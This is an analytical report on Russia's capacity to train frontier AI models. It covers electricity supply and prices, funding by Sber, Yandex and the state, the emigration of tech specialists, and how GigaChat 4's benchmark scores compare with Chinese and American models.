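The bans freed some electricity. Data centres in Siberia, including crypto mines, used 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours less over twelve months, equal to about 410 megawatts of constant demand. That would be ample for a 10^26 FLOP cluster, and an abandoned crypto mine already has transformers and a grid connection. But households, railways and aluminium smelters in Siberia are using more electricity, so they have probably taken up some of the surplus.

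War damage is a further risk, especially in western Russia. In August 2025 a Ukrainian drone damaged a transformer at the Kursk nuclear plant, and the operator had to halve one reactor's output. That November, drones set fire to the Shatura power station near Moscow. A training run can restart from its last saved copy after a short power cut, but replacing a large transformer can take a year or more. Siberia is safer, though Ukraine has struck an air base in Irkutsk region and a refinery in Tyumen. Energy companies are now paying for their own air defences, according to *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment.

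### "Take or pay"

On 23 November 2026, Vedomosti reported that the Energy Ministry wanted data centres and mines to pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. The rule would start on 1 January 2027 for sites of about 670 kilowatts or more. Energy minister Sergei Tsivilev had sent the draft to the prime minister on 30 October, and the government was still discussing it in late November.

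Sites below 5 megawatts would immediately pay for at least 70% of their reserved capacity. Those between 5 and 50 megawatts would start at 15% and reach 70% within four years, according to Коммерсантъ. The largest would start at 10% and take six years to reach 70%. Vesti's *Минэнерго предложило режим "бери или плати" для ЦОДов и майнеров* (2026) describes the payment as a charge for transmission, while Коммерсантъ describes it as a charge for the electricity itself, which would cost far more.

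The proposal makes sense of two seemingly conflicting statements. Moscow reportedly ran out of power for new data centres in February 2026 (ServerNews). Yet RIA Novosti's *Дефицита энергомощностей для ЦОДов в России нет, заявили в Минэнерго* (2026) quotes Andrei Maksimov, a department head at the ministry, who told senators in November that Russia was nowhere near a shortage because connected sites used less than 40% of their capacity. Both can be true if companies reserve power long before they have servers to use it.

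Maksimov's figure of 40% utilisation can't include cryptocurrency mines. The System Operator estimates that data centres and mines together used about 29.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 3.4 gigawatts, which is more than three quarters of their permitted load. If he meant the 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that NF Group counts, around 1.1 gigawatts are idle, spread over many buildings.

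The charge would fall hardest on a company that can't predict when its chips will arrive. Suppose Sber reserved 100 megawatts but gray importers delivered only enough accelerators to use 30. By the end of the six-year transition, it would be paying for the 70 megawatts it wasn't using. The sensible response would be to reserve less, but that would make it harder to expand quickly if a large shipment arrived. Industry representatives, who would object to almost any new charge, also warn that the rule would worsen the capacity shortage.

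### How cheap is the power?

Published prices for large industrial users are hard to compare, because they depend on the voltage, the time of use and the cost of transmission. The table uses one retailer's volumes and purchase costs from RUSENERGO's *Структура и объем затрат на производство в июне 2026 года* (2026), converted at 82 rubles to the dollar:

| Region | Rubles per kWh | US cents per kWh |
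|---|---|---|
| Tula | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Moscow | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| Orenburg | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Omsk | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| Tyumen | 4.4 | 5.3 |

These figures are rough, since a retailer with larger or smaller customers would report different costs. Still, power in Moscow is not cheap. American industrial users pay an average of 8 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and power in Tyumen, in the gas-producing part of western Siberia, costs about 3 cents less than that.

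Electricity is probably even cheaper in Irkutsk, where the household price cap for 2027 is 2.39 rubles, compared with 10.18 in Moscow, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *ФАС рассчитала предельные тарифы на электроэнергию на 2027 год* (2026). Industrial prices differ from household prices, but the dams lower both.

Electricity prices are also rising. The consultancy SKM.PRO expects wholesale power to cost 6.5 to 6.9 rubles a kilowatt-hour by 2042 (Коммерсантъ). Putin has ordered officials to keep Russian electricity 20% cheaper than China's (SIA, *«Китайский потолок»*, 2026). The state may therefore hold prices down for industry and make up the difference elsewhere.

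### What is cheap power worth?

A one-gigawatt site that pays 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour saves

1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.03 ≈ $263 million a year.

Cooling would add perhaps a fifth to that. Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. If $30 billion of this pays for chips, servers and networks that last five years, and $8 billion for buildings and power equipment that last fifteen, the yearly costs are roughly as follows:

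| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | $6.0 billion |
| Buildings, power and cooling equipment | $0.5 billion |
| Electricity at 8 cents | $0.7 billion |
| Saving if electricity costs 5 cents | $0.26 billion |

The saving is about 4% of the yearly cost of the chips and buildings. The split between equipment and buildings is an assumption, but changing it doesn't alter the conclusion much.

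A Russian buyer would lose the year's saving if the finished site sat idle for two weeks, at about $18 million a day, or if the computing equipment cost 4.4% more. Gray-market B300 servers cost five to six times the American price.

Cheap power would save a 10^26 FLOP cluster only about $7 million a year, while its servers would cost at least $1.1 billion. The saving would be larger with Chinese accelerators, which generally need more electricity for the same work. But even if they needed three times as much, the saving would be about $21 million a year, compared with $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion for the chips.

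Electricity matters more in the United States than in Russia. US developers can buy accelerators faster than they can find places to power them, so a site with a ready grid connection can start earning money months earlier. Russia has connected sites but lacks the accelerators to fill them. Maksimov said that a grid connection makes up only about 2% of the cost of building the site itself, and that the main expense is the servers.

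He also said that filling the connected sites would take several tens of trillions of rubles, which looks much too high. Even 20 trillion rubles is $240 billion, enough to pay for more than six gigawatts at Colossus 2's cost. Russia has only about five gigawatts connected, including mines. Higher Russian prices could explain part of the difference, or he may have counted sites that are still only planned.

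### What can Sber and Yandex afford?

There is no reliable public figure for what Sber or Yandex spends on AI accelerators. TAdviser estimates that the entire Russian accelerator market was worth about $750 million in 2025, and the server market about $2.1 billion. Unless those estimates miss large private deals, the two companies together spent less than $1 billion on accelerators inside Russia that year.

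Sber earned about 1.7 trillion rubles ($21 billion) in 2025. It pays half its profit to shareholders, the largest of which is the state, and needs much of the rest as a reserve against bad loans. A one-gigawatt site would cost nearly two years' profit, which no bank could justify for a single project. The 1,740 B300 servers for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about 5% of one year's profit at American prices, which Sber could pay easily, or 28% at gray-market prices, which it could pay with some difficulty. Experts put the whole cost of developing GigaChat 4 at $75 million at most.

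Yandex has less money to spend. It earned about 280 billion rubles ($3.4 billion) in 2025 before interest, tax and depreciation, and has to invest in taxis, deliveries and online shopping as well as AI. At gray-market prices, the same servers would cost more than a year and a half of those earnings.

On 12 November 2026, Gref said that Sber might buy companies in the data-centre market as it expands its cloud business. RB.RU's *«Хотим стать компанией номер один»* (2026) reports that he wants Sber to become the leading supplier of AI services to its customers. Buying an existing data centre would quickly give Sber halls and grid connections in Moscow, where new ones are hard to obtain. It would add little training capacity unless the seller also owned accelerators.

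Borrowing is expensive. The central bank's key interest rate peaked at 21% in late 2024 and was still 16% at the end of 2025. ServerNews still described it as high in November 2026. Each percentage point of interest on $38 billion costs $380 million in the first year, more than the saving from cheap power. Inflation will reduce the real burden of a ruble debt, but the borrower still needs the cash to pay the interest. Sovcombank, a large private bank, expected spending on new Russian data centres to fall by a third in 2026 (ServerNews).

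Foreign competitors spend far more. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, more than four times what Russia spent on servers in 2025. OpenAI's commitment for 2026, about $50 billion, is 67 times the size of the Russian accelerator market. Amazon told investors in February that it expected to invest around $200 billion during the year, though that figure also covers warehouses and other equipment.

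Private investors could make up some of the difference, but sanctions cut Russian companies off from Western capital markets. Kiselev argues that Russia's weak property rights and courts would keep investors away even without sanctions. He points to Nebius, a Dutch-based company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, which has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing. No foreign company would give a contract like that to a data centre in Russia, where state agencies can demand access to its data. This is a strong reason to doubt that Russia could produce a company like OpenAI, which would need customers and investors, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could fund a single large training run, because a state can pay for one without expecting a profit.

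### Would the state pay?

*The Kremlin*, an analysis by the Indian foreign-policy institute Gateway House, calls the state the main financier of Russian AI. Much of the documented support is small. Skolkovo, the government's technology hub, gives promising companies tax exemptions and grants of up to $5 million. The largest grant would buy eight B300 servers at the American price, or one at the gray-market price. The state also plans to spend 250 billion rubles on microelectronics over three years, about $1 billion a year, but this money is for making chips in Russia rather than buying accelerators.

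Russia's 2026 budget set aside 12.9 trillion rubles ($157 billion) for defence. The servers for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost 0.7% of that at American prices and less than 4% at gray-market prices, so the government could afford one frontier-scale run if it wanted one badly enough. A gigawatt site would cost about a quarter of the defence budget, and it is hard to imagine the government spending that much on one during a war.

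The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, interprets Russia's strategy as favouring applied and military uses of AI over frontier models. A good deal of evidence supports this. A drone that finds its target without satellite navigation is useful to the army now and needs only a small model. Gateway House describes a state platform that helps doctors interpret scans in 2,000 hospitals. Both projects need far less compute than 10^26 FLOP.

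Official statements often sound more ambitious. In November 2025, Putin said that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign AI systems and needed its own language models. He repeated the goal of a sovereign AI ecosystem at the St Petersburg economic forum in 2026. A Presidential Commission on AI now coordinates ministries, companies and security agencies. Gref's promise to show "the whole technology stack" in 2027 also counts as an official statement, because the state controls his bank.

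These aims can be reconciled. A government that wants independence needs a model that it controls and that works well enough in Russian for schools, offices and the army, but it doesn't need the best model in the world. GigaChat 4 may already meet that standard, and Kiselev describes the GigaChat models as niche products made mainly for the domestic market and the state sector. A commission can speed up their adoption without paying for a much larger training run.

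Energy policy also suggests that frontier training is not a priority. Russia has ordered private operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state, and may soon charge them for electricity they don't use. A government in a hurry to build a huge training site would probably offer data centres cheap loans and guaranteed power. The ministry is looking for places in Siberia where companies could train models, and the government plans to simplify imports of data-centre equipment (ServerNews), but these measures would help data centres of any kind. There is no public sign of a state order for tens of thousands of accelerators.

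Russia's spending priorities could change quickly if its leaders came to see frontier models as weapons. The army already gets priority in the budget, and a secret military programme wouldn't need to satisfy investors or recover its costs. Russia would then have more trouble finding someone willing to sell it the servers than paying for them.

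## How much AI talent has Russia lost since 2022?

Roughly a tenth of Russia's active open-source developers moved abroad around the start of the full-scale war, and they had been more productive than those who stayed. Nobody has counted how many of the few hundred people able to run a very large training job have left. Enough of them remain for Sber and Yandex to train models from scratch, so the shortage of chips probably holds Russian AI back more than the loss of staff.

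### The official figures

In December 2022, Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly 10% of the total, were abroad, according to Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022). He added that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies while living in "friendly" countries (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2022).

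In April 2024 the ministry said two thirds of the IT specialists who left in 2022 had returned. Interfax's *Two thirds of IT specialists who left Russia in 2022 returned* adds that the IT workforce grew by 13% in 2023, to 857,000. The ministry was responding to a report that one immigration consultancy had seen a 233% jump in Russian tech workers' demand for European residence permits (The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024)). Neither side's evidence is strong, because the ministry wanted to play down the exodus and the consultancy's percentage could represent a few dozen clients.

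OutRush, an academic project that surveys Russian emigrants, found far fewer returns. Its researchers followed 8,500 emigrants in more than 100 countries, 43% of whom worked in tech. Mironenko reports in *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* that only 8% went back to Russia between summer 2023 and 2024. At that rate, it would take about 13 years for two thirds to return. The researchers estimate that roughly as many people leave each year as come back.

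Some of the difference comes from timing. Many people fled in March or September 2022 and returned within months, before the period that OutRush studied. If the ministry counted them, both sides could be right. But Shadayev's 100,000 had not come back by December 2022, and there is little sign that most of them have returned since.

### What developers' profiles show

Johannes Wachs, a researcher in Vienna, used GitHub, a site where programmers share code and many list where they live. Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, started with 15,543 active developers who had listed a Russian location in February 2021. He checked their profiles again in June and November 2022 and did the same for developers in ten other countries in the region:

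| Change since February 2021 | Russia, June 2022 | Russia, November 2022 | Ten comparison countries, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a new country | 7.4% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Lists no valid location | 11.3% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| Deleted the profile | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Total | 21.7% | 27.8% | 7.8% |

Some developers would have moved or deleted their profiles without a war. After the rates for the comparison countries are subtracted, the share of Russian developers who moved is 8%, or up to 20% if those who may have moved are included. The true figure is probably closer to 8%, because programmers who stayed in Moscow had good reason to hide their location from foreign clients.

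The developers who left had been more active than those who still listed a Russian location, averaging 418 code contributions in 2019 and 2020 compared with 301. They also had more than twice as many collaborators, and 43% had worked with developers abroad, compared with 24% of those who stayed. Wachs removed the leavers from a network of who had worked with whom, then did the same with randomly chosen developers 1,000 times. Removing the leavers broke up the network more, so Russia had lost many of the people who connected its projects.

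The study's first snapshot predates the invasion by a year, so some of the moves had nothing to do with the war. Its data ends in November 2022, too early to show who came back. It also covers only public code, so it misses the private code that Sber's engineers do much of their work on.

### What publications show about researchers

Researchers list their employer on each paper, so changes in the employer's country give a rough record of migration. Subbotin and Aref (2020) used the publications of more than half a million people and found that Russia lost researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s. From 2009 to 2020, arrivals roughly matched or exceeded departures, according to Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers*.

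The war reversed this. *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) estimates a net loss of about 0.8% of active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024, or about 2.4% in total, with computer science among the worst-hit fields. *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years* (Goble, 2025) cites a finding from Lovakov's university that the outflow has slowed but not reversed. It contrasts this with a statement by the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences that scholars are returning in large numbers.

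Other estimates are less reliable than they look. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) estimates that Russia lost at least 2,500 scientists, using ORCID, an international register of researchers. The reporters observed only about 600 moves. They added roughly 1,000 people to account for records not yet updated, and 900 whose incomplete records suggested they had left. The total could still be too low, because many Russian researchers aren't on the register.

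*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) counts more than 5,500 departures of scholars from Russia in 2023 alone, but this figure is a poor measure of the wartime exodus, especially in AI. The paper counts scholars as departed only if they published from a Russian institution before 2014 and have not done so since. This excludes someone who published in Moscow until 2022 and then moved to Berlin. It also excludes anyone who started publishing after 2013, as most people who build language models probably did.

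Publication data also miss engineers who work for companies and rarely write papers. That may partly explain why they show much smaller losses than GitHub data. Programmers can also move more easily than professors, who depend on laboratories and permanent posts.

### The few hundred people who matter most

Most IT specialists maintain websites, company databases or office networks. A large training run needs a much smaller group who can write fast code for accelerators, keep a cluster running, prepare trillions of tokens and work out why the training error has suddenly jumped. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, including some in business roles. Losing 50 such specialists would harm frontier training more than losing thousands of web developers, but it would hardly change the national figures.

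The only estimate of how many top AI workers have left Russia is a guess by Anna Fedosova, who worked in the country's tech sector and now runs a company in Prague. She told the Wall Street Journal that 70% to 80% of the most talented had left. The article, as republished by To Vima, gives no method for the estimate. Fedosova may well know many of these workers, but her contacts probably include a lot of other emigrants, which could make her estimate too high. Her remark that top AI engineers are very hard to hire in Russia is more convincing because it is closer to what an employer would see directly.

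### How Yandex split in two

More than 10% of Yandex's 19,000 staff had left by August 2022, according to Fortune (2022). The EU had sanctioned the company's founder, Arkady Volozh, that June, and he resigned as chief executive the same day. Some senior managers stayed in Moscow to save the company, while others left because they saw no future there (The Bell's *How the war divided Arkady Volozh and the Yandex management*).

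Yandex's parent company was Dutch and its shares traded in New York, so the two groups could divide the business. The sale took around two years to negotiate. A group of Russian investors completed the purchase in July 2024, paying in cash and shares (Marrow, 2024, *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold in $5.4 billion deal*). The Kremlin required foreign owners leaving Russia to sell at a discount of at least 50%. The buyers got most of the company, including its search, advertising, taxi and online shopping businesses.

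The Dutch parent kept four smaller businesses, in cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and education. Oninvest's *The Secret of Nebius* reports that it also kept the data centre in Finland and its supercomputer. The company renamed itself Nebius, and Volozh returned to run it after the EU lifted its sanctions on him.

Nebius started with about 1,300 employees. More than 1,000 were Yandex staff who had left Russia since the invasion, and 400 engineers with experience in AI, cloud services and digital infrastructure joined the computing business (The Bell). Nebius claimed to have more than 1,000 AI engineers, according to ThePrint, which seems high for a group of that size that also ran an education business. Most of Yandex's 26,000 staff stayed in Russia. Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putins Russia Is Far From Over* (2024) suggests that fear of further departures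 stopped the Kremlin from nationalising Yandex outright.

Nebius rents computing power to AI developers. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth nearly $20 billion, and two months later it signed one with Meta worth $3 billion (The Moscow Times, 2025). A later five-year deal with Meta is worth up to $27 billion. By June 2026 Nebius had more than $45 billion in long-term contracts, according to S&P Global (2026).

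Nebius's revenue reached $981 million between July and September 2026, almost seven times as much as a year earlier. ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports that the company expects to invest $27 billion in 2026, some of it in buildings and power equipment. The total is 36 times the estimated value of Russia's whole accelerator market in 2025. Nebius has contracts for 4 gigawatts of electricity, though its working data centres use much less. Customers are due to pay it $10 billion in advance in 2026, which helps it buy chips.

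### The skill that remains

More than four years after the first wave of departures, Sber released GigaChat 3.5, which used an untried design, and the larger GigaChat 4. Yandex trained a smaller model from scratch in 2026. These models are better evidence of what the remaining specialists can do than any migration count. Either Fedosova's estimate is too high, or the people who stayed and those trained since 2022 were enough to build them.

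However, Sber has demonstrated its skill only on relatively small training runs. Its recent models needed perhaps 1,600 H100s. At the failure rate Meta recorded with Llama 3, a cluster of that size would have an unexpected interruption about every 32 hours. A cluster of 32,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, would have one about every hour and a half. A team can restart the smaller run by hand, but the larger one needs software that finds faults and recovers automatically.

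No Russian company is publicly known to have run a training job on that many chips. Some of the former Yandex engineers best placed to build such a cluster now work at Nebius. Sber's staff could probably learn how with help from published methods, but they would need a large cluster to practise on, and they would lose a lot of time on their first big run while they learned.

### Can Russia keep and replace its specialists?

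In March 2022, Putin responded to the first departures by ordering military deferments and cheap mortgages for staff at accredited IT companies, and tax breaks for the companies. That May, Shadayev said the benefits would keep IT workers in Russia and that big companies still had practically all their core staff (Interfax's *IT sector's backbone staff remains in Russia* (2022)).

The deferment covers young men with a suitable degree who would otherwise have to do a year of compulsory service. When Putin called up reservists in September 2022, the Defence Ministry separately exempted many IT specialists. This probably did not reassure everyone. The share of developers in Wachs's study who listed a new country rose from 7.4% in June to 11.1% in November, although some had moved before the call-up. A deferment also depends on rules that could change, and it requires a worker to stay with an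 accredited employer.

The mortgage scheme began at 5% interest, which became a valuable benefit once the central bank's rate passed 20%. A borrower with such a cheap loan has a reason to stay in the job. But since August 2024 the scheme has excluded new loans for homes in Moscow and St Petersburg, where the main AI teams work, so it may help regional IT companies more than Sber's model developers.

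The IT workforce grew 13% in 2023, which suggests that companies could replace people in ordinary jobs, even though the Labour Ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030. But this growth is a poor measure of whether they could replace specialists, because a new graduate and an experienced cluster engineer each count as one worker. The benefits also gave companies a reason to classify more of their staff as IT workers.

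Russia has a strong base for training replacements. Its schools have long produced winners of international mathematics and programming contests, and Yandex has run a free School of Data Analysis since 2007. The national AI strategy aims for 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022. Putin has also changed the national curriculum to give AI more emphasis (Ostrovsky, *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*, TIME, 2026).

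Moscow State University planned to admit the first 72 students to its new AI faculty in September 2026. The businessman Oleg Deripaska helps fund the faculty, and sponsors cover the $7,000 fee for more than half of the places. The class would barely reduce a shortage of 400,000, but it is more than a third the size of the team credited with DeepSeek-V3. A few dozen graduates a year could matter a great deal if they joined Sber or Yandex and stayed.

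Even a two-year course wouldn't produce graduates until 2028. The faculty can use the university's 2023 supercomputer, which is equivalent to between 100 and 400 H100s. If the students had it to themselves, each would have the equivalent of one to six H100s, which is plenty for learning to train small models. They would have to learn to run thousands of chips on the job, at an employer that had that many.

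### Is talent or hardware the tighter limit?

At a Moscow conference in April 2026, a moderator asked what Russia most needed to get right in AI. Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's younger daughter and the head of Moscow State University's AI institute, answered that "talent is everything" and that everything else follows from it. Ostrovsky notes that she has a doctorate in mathematics but hasn't published AI research. He considers scarce hardware Russia's greatest weakness and thinks the new courses do little to fix it.

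There is a reasonable case for Tikhonova's view. Better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model with the same compute, and people have to find those algorithms. DeepSeek became famous for training strong models on restricted chips, and a brilliant team in Moscow might do the same.

But DeepSeek still had thousands of chips to test its ideas on. If Sber hired another hundred excellent researchers, they would compete with their colleagues for the same accelerators, whereas with 10,000 more H100s its present team could run more experiments at once and train a larger model, though inefficiently at first. Sber's Gref also blamed limited computing capacity for Russia's slow progress.

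Specialists would also cost less than servers. Paying 200 specialists $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, about 1% of Sber's 2025 profit. The servers for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at least $1.1 billion, and perhaps $5.9 billion on the gray market. But money wouldn't bring everyone back. In the OutRush survey, only 54% of emigrants said they would consider returning under any circumstances, including an end to the war.

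Nebius's engineers came largely from Yandex, so they had much the same training and experience as the colleagues they left behind. Outside Russia they could buy Nvidia's chips legally, raise money and sign Western customers, and within two years they were building on a scale that no Russian company approaches. This makes a lack of ability an unlikely explanation for the small size of Russian clusters, though the comparison can't separate the effect of chips from that of capital and customers.

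Kiselev would put the blame further back, on Russia's political system. He recalls the historian Loren Graham warning a Russian audience in 2016 that the country was good at inventing technology but bad at making a business of it: "You want the milk without the cow." He also cites Plata, a fast-growing digital bank in Latin America whose founders all once worked at the Russian bank Tinkoff. His argument helps explain why founders leave, but chip supply is still the more immediate obstacle to a single state-funded training run.

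Hardware therefore seems to limit Russia more than talent does for now, at least for training runs of up to 10^26 FLOP. If Russia somehow obtained several hundred thousand accelerators, talent would probably matter more, because it would need far more people with experience of running huge clusters than it seems to have.

### Does the chip shortage drive researchers away?

A researcher speaking anonymously to Novaya Gazeta Europe cited poor access to equipment, fear of persecution and exclusion from international projects as reasons for leaving. The Moscow Times (2024), citing the science ministry, reported that Russian scholars have also lost most of their access to foreign databases and scientific cloud computing since March 2022.

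A shortage of computing hardware can't explain much of the first exodus. Developers began leaving within weeks of the invasion, when Yandex's and Sber's newest clusters were only months old. According to Mironenko, most people who left after 2022 did so because they opposed the war and the government or feared the draft. Lovakov's data support this. Mathematics, which needs little equipment, was among the worst-hit fields, while dentistry, which needs a lot, lost comparatively few people.

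The chip shortage may matter more to people starting their careers now. A young researcher who wants to train large models can apply to two or three Russian companies with a few thousand chips between them, or look for a job abroad, where a single project might use more than that. Another scientist told Novaya Gazeta Europe that top graduates often decide on a foreign career while they are still studying. No good survey covers why AI engineers in particular leave, so the size of this effect is unknown. If it is large, some of the additional students Russia trains will go to work for foreign laboratories until Russia has more chips for them to use.

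## How far behind the frontier is Russia?

Judging by its test scores, GigaChat 4 is probably about a year behind the best publicly available American models. The gap in computing power is much larger. Sber trained the model with about a twentieth of the compute typical of a strong 2026 model, and it has perhaps a thousandth as many accelerators as OpenAI. Sber can still get fairly close because copying a method takes far less compute than discovering one.

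### The gap in computing

The factor of 20 in training compute rises to about 300 if Vladimir Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's next model is right. Comparing chips gives larger ratios still:

| Measure | Russia | Frontier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | GigaChat 4: 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Typical strong 2026 model: 10^26 FLOP | 20 |
| Largest cluster | Sber: perhaps 1,600 H100-equivalents | Colossus 2: 1.11 million | 700 |
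| One developer's total compute | Sber: 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents | OpenAI, December 2025: 1.74 million | 900 to 1,700 |
| The whole country against one developer | Russia: 12,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents | OpenAI, December 2025: 1.74 million | 90 to 145 |

Sber doesn't publish its chip count, so the figures for Sber are estimated from what its models must have needed for training. They leave out the chips used to serve customers, so Sber's total could be several times higher. OpenAI's total has also grown since December 2025. Even with a generous upward correction for Sber, OpenAI would still have more than a hundred times as much computing power.

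Sber is more than four years behind the frontier in training compute. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and probably used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times as much as Sber used for GigaChat 4. But GigaChat 4 can work on a programming task for hours, which GPT-4 could not do. Because methods improve, training compute is a poor guide to the relative ability of models built several years apart.

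### What do the tests show?

Sber compared GigaChat 4 with five open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral Large 4. Antipov and Faisal took these scores from Sber's technical report (a dash means that neither gives a figure):

| Test | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.89% | – | – | – |
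| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71.26% | 61.80% | 71.67% | 77.78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.91% | 43.42% | – | – |
| DeepSWE | 35.40% | 74.34% | – | – |

Antipov writes only "DeepSeek 4.1", but the Flash version is the only 4.1 model in Sber's comparison.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model edits the code to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works. GigaChat 4's score is high, but the test no longer separates strong models well. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that models now approach 100%, possibly because the problems are in their training data.

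On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a server, GigaChat 4 beat DeepSeek's model by more than nine points and almost tied with GLM-5.3. These results are Sber's best evidence that it can compete with Chinese developers on agent tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, written by specialists. GigaChat 4 answered just over half as many correctly as DeepSeek's model did.

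DeepSWE is a programming test with longer tasks than SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects were all written from scratch, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. A hand-written program checks how the finished software behaves. Datacurve, which made the test, says the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with about 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier test. Datacurve designed DeepSWE to separate models that score almost the same on older tests.

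GigaChat 4 completed fewer than half as many DeepSWE tasks as DeepSeek V4 Flash, even though Flash is from DeepSeek's smaller line and has 284 billion parameters, 40% of GigaChat 4's total.

Sber's publicity emphasizes combined scores, which look better. ITWeb reports a programming score of 85 points for GigaChat 4. That is hard to reconcile with its 35.40% on DeepSWE unless Sber left that test out or averaged it with much easier ones. On general tasks, such as following instructions and reading long documents, GigaChat 4 tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 87 points.

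GigaChat 4's clearest lead is in Russian conversation. It scored 86 points, compared with 82 for Qwen 3.5 and 73 for GLM-5.3, according to *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026), a version of Sber's press release published by the regional news agency Псковское агентство информации. The lead is plausible because Sber has designed its models around Russian from the start. Conversational ability in Russian may matter more to a Russian school or government office than performance on DeepSWE.

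### Missing rivals and missing outside tests

The comparison leaves out the strongest open-weight models. Faisal names Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 as missing. Moonshot had also published the parameters of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, three weeks before Sber released GigaChat 4. The comparison also includes no closed models, which developers offer only as a service, so Sber's claim to have joined the "leader group" applies only to the models it chose.

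No independent evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 by 28 November, according to Faisal. Anyone with 16 H100s can run its 8-bit version, so outside results could come quickly. But US blocking sanctions may discourage American evaluators, who run many of the best-known tests.

The lack of outside results matters because scores depend heavily on how a developer runs the test. In its July model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, Sber reported 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.48% on Terminal-Bench 2. In its November technical report, it reported 64.70% and 30.30%. The most likely explanation is that the July scores are for the version that answers immediately and the November scores are for a separate reasoning version. Different test software could also have contributed.

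Outsiders have doubted Sber's figures before. In the June 2025 newsletter issue *Import AI 417*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out that Sber's score on a simple coding test jumped from 0.378 for its open model to 0.871 for its closed GigaChat 2 Max. He found this improbable, and concluded that Russia would not be competitive at the frontier and would struggle even with small open models. His prediction about the frontier has held up, but the one about small open models now looks too harsh, given Yandex's good results with Alice AI Foundation.

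### How many months behind?

On 23 September 2026, Gref said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones "by all estimates", and that he feared the lag would persist (Govorit Moskva). He didn't say which estimates or which Chinese models he meant. He has some reason to stress the gap because he wants more chips, but he also runs a company that sells AI, which gives him at least as much reason to play it down.

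Sber's own July results are roughly consistent with his view. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, while DeepSeek V3.2, released seven months earlier, averaged 61.0.

Chinese models are themselves behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

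Adding Gref's six months to Raschka's three gives nine months, but the sum is only a rough guide. Gref spoke before GigaChat 4 came out, and the two estimates probably rest on different tests. Also, if Sber has reached the level of Chinese models from six months ago, the sum should use how far behind the frontier those models were then, not how far behind Kimi is now. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, which would make the total ten months.

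The measured lag of open models behind closed ones is longer on tests whose questions aren't published. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a LessWrong post, covers 17 benchmarks and measures the time between the first closed model to pass a given score on each and the first open one. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The post suggests that open-model developers either fail to filter test questions out of their training data or tune their models to the tests. Some of the difference could be measurement error, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes degrade them slightly.

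With eight to ten months in place of Raschka's three, Sber would be 14 to 16 months behind. Its individual scores suggest a similar range:

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Earlier closed model | Release of that model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.91% | GPT-5, about 25% | August 2025 | Almost 16 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.89% | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | November 2025 | 12 months |
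| DeepSWE | 35.40% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 37% | May 2026 | At least 6 months |

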